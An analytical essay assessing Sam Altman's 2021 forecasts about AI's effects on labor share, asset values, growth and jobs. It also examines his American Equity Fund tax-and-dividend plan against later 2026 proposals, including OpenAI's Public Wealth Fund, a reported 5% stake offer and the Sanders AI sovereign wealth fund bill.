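The labor share in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. The average for the decade up to then, which includes early 2021, when Altman published the essay, was 55.6%. Altman got the direction right, but AI probably explains little of the decline. The share was above 60% around 2000, and most of the drop happened before ChatGPT was released. Economists have blamed import competition, the growth of a few very profitable companies and older kinds of automation, but they still disagree about how much each matters.

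Company values have risen faster than Altman assumed. If $50 trillion doubles in ten years, it should reach about $74 trillion by the end of 2026, a rise of 49%. The S&P 500 index of large American companies had already gained about 73% by the end of 2025, compared with the 39% implied by doubling in ten years. After inflation, the gain was still about 40%.

AI has clearly contributed to the rise in American companies' market value. Nvidia, whose chips train and run most AI systems, was worth about $330 billion when the essay appeared and about $4.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Its gain of more than $4 trillion is about a fifth of the growth Altman's path required of all American companies over the same period. But these prices depend on the profits investors expect AI to bring, and those expectations may change. Altman's planning assumption can't be judged until 2031.

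The value of land is harder to measure because buyers usually pay for a plot and its building together. On Altman's path, it would rise from $30 trillion to about $45 trillion by the end of 2026. American house prices rose by about a third between March 2021 and late 2025, close to the roughly 38% his path implies. Much of that rise came in 2021 and early 2022, when mortgage rates were very low and many people worked from home. There is no sign yet that buyers are paying more for land because they expect AI to make everything else abundant.

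The share of workers who quit their jobs each month may be the most useful measure of bargaining power, since people mostly quit when they can find something better. It fell from a peak of about 3% in the winter of 2021–22 to about 2% in 2025. Workers have clearly lost bargaining power, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and higher interest rates explain it at least as well as AI does.

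Altman now talks mainly about this third meaning. At the March conference he said that capitalism has depended on "somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital", and that this changes if it becomes hard in many jobs "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, treats the remark as an admission that the balance is already changing. But Altman's wording was conditional, and the 2025 figures fit a warning about the future better than a description of what AI has already done.

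### Growth

The 2021 essay forecast extremely rapid growth once AI started to arrive. AI now has more than a billion users, so by any ordinary reading it has arrived. Yet the American economy grew at a normal rate, between 2% and 3% after inflation, in each year from 2022 to 2025.

The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centers has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes on imports, such as chips made in Asia. Adding the extra spending by people whose shares have gone up brings the total to about 0.6%. Both effects come from spending on AI or because of it, whereas Altman expected growth to come from AI doing useful work. Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". The growth forecast is therefore not met, even though its condition has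 come true.

Altman has since changed the forecast, making it much harder to check. In March 2026 he said he could imagine a productivity boom in which the quality of life goes "up and up" while GDP, as currently measured, goes "down and down". He admitted he did not know what living in a "forever deflationary world" would mean. He repeated in December that AI would be massively deflationary and that GDP might fall while society became far richer, according to a Chinese translation of the interview by 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026).

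GDP in current dollars can fall during a boom. If a country produces twice as much of everything and prices fall by three quarters, its GDP in current dollars halves. Real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes, would double. It could fail to reflect the boom only if much of what AI provides were free or improved in ways that statisticians didn't count. That does happen, and economists have argued about it since the early days of the internet. Still, someone who predicted rapid growth when writing in 2021 and falling GDP when writing in 2026 can claim to have been right whether GDP rises or falls.

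### Jobs

Altman's forecast about wages has not come true either, but it is pending. It depends on "sufficiently powerful AI", and the best model still falls short on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If the forecast does come true, the first signs would probably appear among young office workers, who do the simple tasks that AI learned first.

There are some signs that AI is affecting young workers' jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Research by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no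 meaningful change in unemployment among exposed workers up to March 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Sam Altman Walks Back AI Jobs Apocalypse Warning Ahead of IPO Season*.

These results are more consistent than they first appear, because a company that stops hiring juniors but keeps its existing staff will shut out young people long before any layoffs show up in the unemployment figures. But the timing makes it hard to be sure that AI is the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had hired too many people during the pandemic. Neither the American nor the French result shows wages heading toward zero.

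In May 2026, Altman told a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", the bank reports in *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He said that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had similarly told the GovAI seminar four years earlier that his economic predictions were "probably bad".

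Altman explained that people care about dealing with other people. He had let an AI answer his emails and Slack messages, and found that he did not want to give up that part of his life. This is a reasonable point about a chief executive's messages, but it is weak evidence about the work of a junior analyst who mainly produces spreadsheets. His host, Commonwealth Bank, also fits his explanation poorly. It is one of several large employers, along with HSBC, Standard Chartered and Amazon, that have acknowledged that AI is replacing or reshaping some roles, according to StratNews Global's *OpenAI CEO Admits He Was Wrong About AI Replacing Workers*.

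Some observers suspect that Altman had other reasons for sounding more cheerful. OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock-market listing that could value it at $1 trillion (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*). The newsletter Briefs, which reported that OpenAI planned to raise as much as $60 billion, called a soft message on jobs "a useful one" for a company about to ask investors for that much money. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Schneid that Americans feel quite negative about AI, and that it is hard to tell whether the industry has changed its forecasts or is "just trying to change the narrative".

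The suspicion is reasonable, since Altman gained from the new message whether or not he believed it. But the employment figures available in May supported him. And his remark in August about being "too ambitious on timelines" is an odd thing to tell future shareholders, because slow adoption slows sales. Altman also gave his critics a date by which to judge him. When the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, asked about productivity, Altman said that companies needed a little longer to work out how to use AI, and that if people were still asking the same question a year later, "I'd be more concerned".

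## The American Equity Fund and the plans that followed it

Altman wanted to make every American a part-owner of the economy well before OpenAI had anything to sell. He set out the idea in *American Equity*, a blog post that Quartz reported on in November 2017. Every adult citizen would get a yearly share of American GDP, starting at a few hundred dollars. The total would rise to between 10% and 20% of GDP once GDP per person had doubled. He admitted that the plan would need a lot of new funding, but said little about where to find it. The 2021 essay named two sources, companies and land, and proposed giving people actual shares in companies.

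### How the fund would work

Under the American Equity Fund, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value every year, most easily by issuing new shares. A company worth $100 billion would give the fund $2.5 billion of stock. It would lose no cash, but its existing shareholders would own a slightly smaller share. About 22% of the company would pass to the fund within ten years, and about half within 27. Landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, in dollars.

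Each year the fund would pay dollars and shares to every citizen over 18, to use as they liked. Altman would forbid people to sell, pledge or borrow against future payments, because some would otherwise trade a lifetime of income for a lump sum.

Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, while everyone who owns a share wants its price to rise. At the GovAI seminar he compared giving someone $3,000 with giving them one share of Amazon. If Amazon's share price then rose 25%, he said, the person with cash would resent Jeff Bezos, while the person with the share would be delighted. Gale thought the difference would be small at first, but that people were more likely to save shares than cash, which could build up their wealth over ten or twenty years.

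Altman's fund would give people a lasting stake in companies only if they kept their shares. People who are behind on the rent will sell them, probably to someone richer. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and ownership ended up with managers and a few investors. Altman's fund would do better because it would hand out new shares every year, but poorer people might still end up with income from selling shares instead of lasting ownership.

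### The dividend

Altman assumes that American companies will be worth $100 trillion and private land $60 trillion by 2031. He subtracts 15% because the tax itself would make both less attractive to own, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, about as much as the federal government collected in 2019. Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600 each, with $8,500 in shares and $5,100 in cash. Altman rounds the total to $13,500.

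The assumed 15% fall in asset values looks too small. Suppose a plot of land earns $5,000 a year in rent and sells for $100,000, a return of 5%. Under a 2.5% annual tax on its value, a buyer who still wants 5% would offer only about $66,700, a third less, because the tax would take $1,667 of the rent and leave $3,333. If company values fell as much, the dividend would be about $10,700. The calculation also assumes that every company is taxed, although the plan exempts smaller ones.

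The plan would also tax some land twice, because a company's market value includes the land it owns. A supermarket chain worth $100 billion, including $20 billion of land under its stores, would pay $2.5 billion in shares and another $500 million in cash. Altman does not mention this. Congress could let companies deduct one tax from the other, but that would shrink the dividend again. But company values have so far grown faster than he assumed, and even $10,000 a year would make a great difference to a poor household.

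### When the full tax would start

Altman wanted to begin with small payments and apply the full 2.5% only once GDP had grown by 50% from the day the law passed. His benchmark, the 13 years of growth up to 2019, shows that he meant GDP in current dollars. US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures show that GDP grew by about 55% in current dollars between 2006 and 2019, but by only about 26% after inflation.

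If Congress had passed the law in March 2021, the choice of GDP measure would have greatly affected when the full tax began. By the third quarter of 2025, GDP in current dollars was about 37% higher, though output had grown by only about 14%. Prices had risen by about 20%, so inflation alone would have moved the country nearly halfway to the full tax. At recent growth rates, GDP in current dollars would reach the threshold in 2027, while GDP after inflation would reach it in about 2036.

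The delay was supposed to last until the country was much richer, but because the trigger was set in current dollars, ordinary inflation would have ended it early. Falling prices would prolong it. If AI made measured GDP fall, as Altman now thinks possible, the trigger might never be reached, just when the fund was most needed. A trigger based on inflation-adjusted GDP would largely avoid both problems.

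### Valuation, avoidance and the Constitution

Altman told the seminar that a wealth tax on people would be great but too hard to run, whereas anyone can look up a company's share price. Only listed companies have such a price, however. Under his plan, private companies with more than $1 billion in revenue could build up their tax bill in shares for a limited time until they went public, and would pay in cash if they never did. A company that stayed private would still need a valuation to determine how much cash it owed.

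Valuing land is harder still. Altman suggests using either federal assessors or the local governments that already assess property. If too many sales in an area were far above or below the official values, the government would reassess the whole area. If that failed, he would tax land and buildings together at a lower rate. This would work, but it would give up the main advantage of a land tax, which is that it can't reduce the supply of what it taxes. A tax on buildings can lead people to build less.

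Gale worried that people would avoid a tax on companies and land by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he did not much mind, since a yacht does not compound in value the way a company does. He had accepted some unfairness in exchange for a tax the government could collect.

Companies might also move abroad. To address this, Altman proposed a test based on how much of a company's revenue comes from America. Gale thought the international problems were solvable, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on their American income. But the test would presumably make Toyota owe shares to American citizens, and Japan could then demand Apple shares for its own citizens. Altman hoped that all countries would agree on one rate, but conceded that this was "probably a pipe dream".

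Altman also saw a larger problem, for which he offered no solution. The tax would encourage companies to pay money to shareholders instead of investing it. A company that paid out $10 billion would reduce its market value by about that much, and so save about $250 million in tax every year.

The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. It requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on land is the standard example. Two states with equal populations would owe the same total, so if land in one were worth three times as much, landowners in the other would pay three times the rate. Congress last imposed such a tax in 1861. The Sixteenth Amendment removed this requirement only for income taxes, so a uniform land tax would need another amendment. The amendment Altman proposes has a different purpose, which is to limit the tax rate so that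 voters cannot keep awarding themselves more money.

The company tax has better prospects. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax as an excise on the privilege of doing business as a corporation, and Congress doesn't have to divide excises among the states by population. But that tax was based on income, and the court might treat a yearly tax on a company's whole value differently.

### Power and popularity

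The journalist Ezra Klein made the most damaging objection in a June 2021 interview with Altman, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*. If AI makes the owners of companies and land more powerful, he asked, who will be strong enough to tax them? He said that "policy reflects power" and does not come before it. Altman answered that handing out shares would itself transfer some power over time. Klein replied that people would need power first to get the policy passed. Altman agreed and said that if there was "a big bug in my thinking", this was probably it.

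The objection suggests that Congress should act early, while workers still have bargaining power and votes still count for more than capital. Altman's phase-in fits that advice, because the law would pass before the sums involved became large. But the phase-in does not explain why the owners would let the law pass.

His own explanation was that the system would be "enormously popular", so politicians who took it up early would become popular too. The arithmetic partly supports him. At $13,600 each, a couple would receive $27,200 a year, more than the tax on any plot worth less than about $1.1 million, so most homeowners would come out ahead. But the value of their land and retirement savings would fall at once, and property taxes are already among the least popular taxes in America.

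Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and politicians who cut it risk a backlash from voters. This shows how popular such a payment can be once people receive it, but Alaska did not have to tax anyone's home to start one. No American legislature has passed anything like Altman's fund. That doesn't prove him wrong, because Congress often fails to pass popular laws and he was forecasting how people would feel about a system that does not exist. The forecast is still pending, but no prominent politician has taken up the plan in five years, which counts against his claim that early supporters would be rewarded.

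### Cash, compute and a Public Wealth Fund

While Altman was promoting ownership, he was also helping to fund a large trial of cash payments. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that grew out of a project he began at Y Combinator in 2016, recruited 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month.

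OpenResearch published the first results in July 2024. People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group and earned about $1,500 less a year, excluding the payments. They spent more on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to others. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second.

The trial paid people $12,000 a year, close to the fund's dividend, so it is useful evidence about the plan. It suggests that most people would keep working and would be better off by most of the amount they received. But it could not test what happens when everyone gets the payment for life and landowners and companies pay for it. It also did not test Altman's central claim, that owning shares changes how people feel about other people's success.

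By then he had also suggested, on a podcast in May 2024, that everyone might get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, resell or give away. In *Three Observations*, in February 2025, he mentioned a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, calling it a strange-sounding idea. Unlike the American Equity Fund, it would reach people outside the United States. But the price of AI work is falling so fast that a fixed allowance of it would soon be worth very little to anyone who wanted to sell it. A fixed percentage of all compute would hold its value better, but someone would still have to make the companies that own the chips hand it over.

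On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage on financing, which leaves "policymakers and AI companies" to work out how to start the fund. OpenAI's paper sets no tax rate or size for the fund. Tech Policy Press complained of "vague mechanisms", and Gardels had to go back to Altman's 2.5% tax to show how one might pay for it.

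OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", although Altman had published a tax rate, a tax base and a dividend five years earlier. In August, OpenAI awarded grants to 14 outside projects to test and develop the paper's ideas.

The paper's tax proposals also depart from the essay. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI wants to shift taxes from wages toward corporate income and capital gains, and raises the possibility of taxing automated labor. In 2021 Altman had rejected taxing profits because companies can hide them so easily. Gale had told him at the seminar that a robot tax was "a really bad idea", since nobody can define a robot without including washing machines and Microsoft Windows.

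Later that April Altman said he believed in universal basic income less than he once had, and now preferred some form of collective ownership. This was a smaller change than it sounds, because he had told Klein in 2021 that basic income was "a small part of the solution" and that owning a slice of the important assets was better than a fixed monthly payment. He was returning to the principle of the American Equity Fund, but without the taxes that would have paid for it.

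### Five percent or half

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. Other reports gave a range of 1% to 5%, and the talks had been going on for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* says Altman also wanted every leading AI company to do the same, and calls the offer a bad bargain.

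Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $170 to each of 250 million adults. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each adult would get about $7 a year. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic at about $7.7 trillion. If all four companies contributed 5%, the one-time payment would rise to about $1,540. The 2021 tax, at its full rate, would have taken 5% of OpenAI in two years and continued every year after that.

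The fund's size matters if it is meant to replace lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect. OpenAI's 5% would cover a little over one day of those earnings, while the American Equity Fund, on Altman's figures, would have covered more than three months. Prospect also suggests that AI companies may see such a fund as a way to fend off regulation.

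Altman has kept the idea of public ownership but dropped most of what made it expensive for owners. He no longer proposes the land tax, which would have supplied more than a third of the dividend and all of the fund's cash. The omission is odd because he still expects land to become more valuable as AI makes other things cheaper. He has also replaced the yearly levy on every large company with a one-time gift from any AI companies willing to make one.

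OpenAI's history is a reason to prefer a law to a promise. In 2021 the company had a cap on what its investors could earn, and Altman told Klein that OpenAI had already settled how its public ownership would work once returns passed the cap, saying, "The ink is dry on that." OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its nonprofit foundation kept about a quarter of the company, well over 5%, but the public had no say in the change.

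Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock. The fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A yearly dividend of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

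| Plan | Who gives up shares | How much | What a person would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (2021) | All large companies; landowners pay cash | 2.5% every year | About $13,600 a year by 2031, on Altman's assumptions |
| Public Wealth Fund (April 2026) | Not specified | Not specified | A share of the returns, size not specified |
| Reported OpenAI offer (July 2026) | OpenAI, and others if willing | Up to 5%, once | About $170, once, if paid out |
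| Sanders bill (June 2026) | The largest AI companies | 50%, once | About $1,000 a year |

In the op-ed *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, the investor Scott Stanford complains that all the 2026 proposals leave the shares with the government, and that none explains what a citizen would receive. The second complaint is unfair to the Sanders bill, which provides for direct payments. He is right about the first, which is a change from 2021, when Altman wanted citizens to hold the shares themselves. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get votes and seats on company boards. This addresses Klein's point about power better than dividing the shares among 250 million people would, but it would also give whoever runs the government a great deal of influence over AI.

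The bill has two other weaknesses, both described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. Sanders calls the transfer an excise tax, presumably to avoid the rule on direct taxes, but a court might well treat taking half a company as a seizure of property. The report, published in August, also notes that American stocks were historically expensive that month. If AI shares lost half their value, the $1,000 would halve too. Altman's 2021 fund would be safer, because it would hold shares in companies of every kind and collect a land tax.

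The idea has support in the White House, at least in principle. President Trump, whose administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, said in June that making the public partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Stan (2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for giving citizens shares in AI companies. By early December Congress had not passed the Sanders bill, and neither Congress nor the White House had set up a fund.

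The closest thing to the fund in American law is much smaller and has little to do with AI. Under a tax law that Trump signed in July 2025, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before turning 18. The accounts make those children owners, as Altman wanted, but taxpayers provide the money, and companies and landowners give up nothing.
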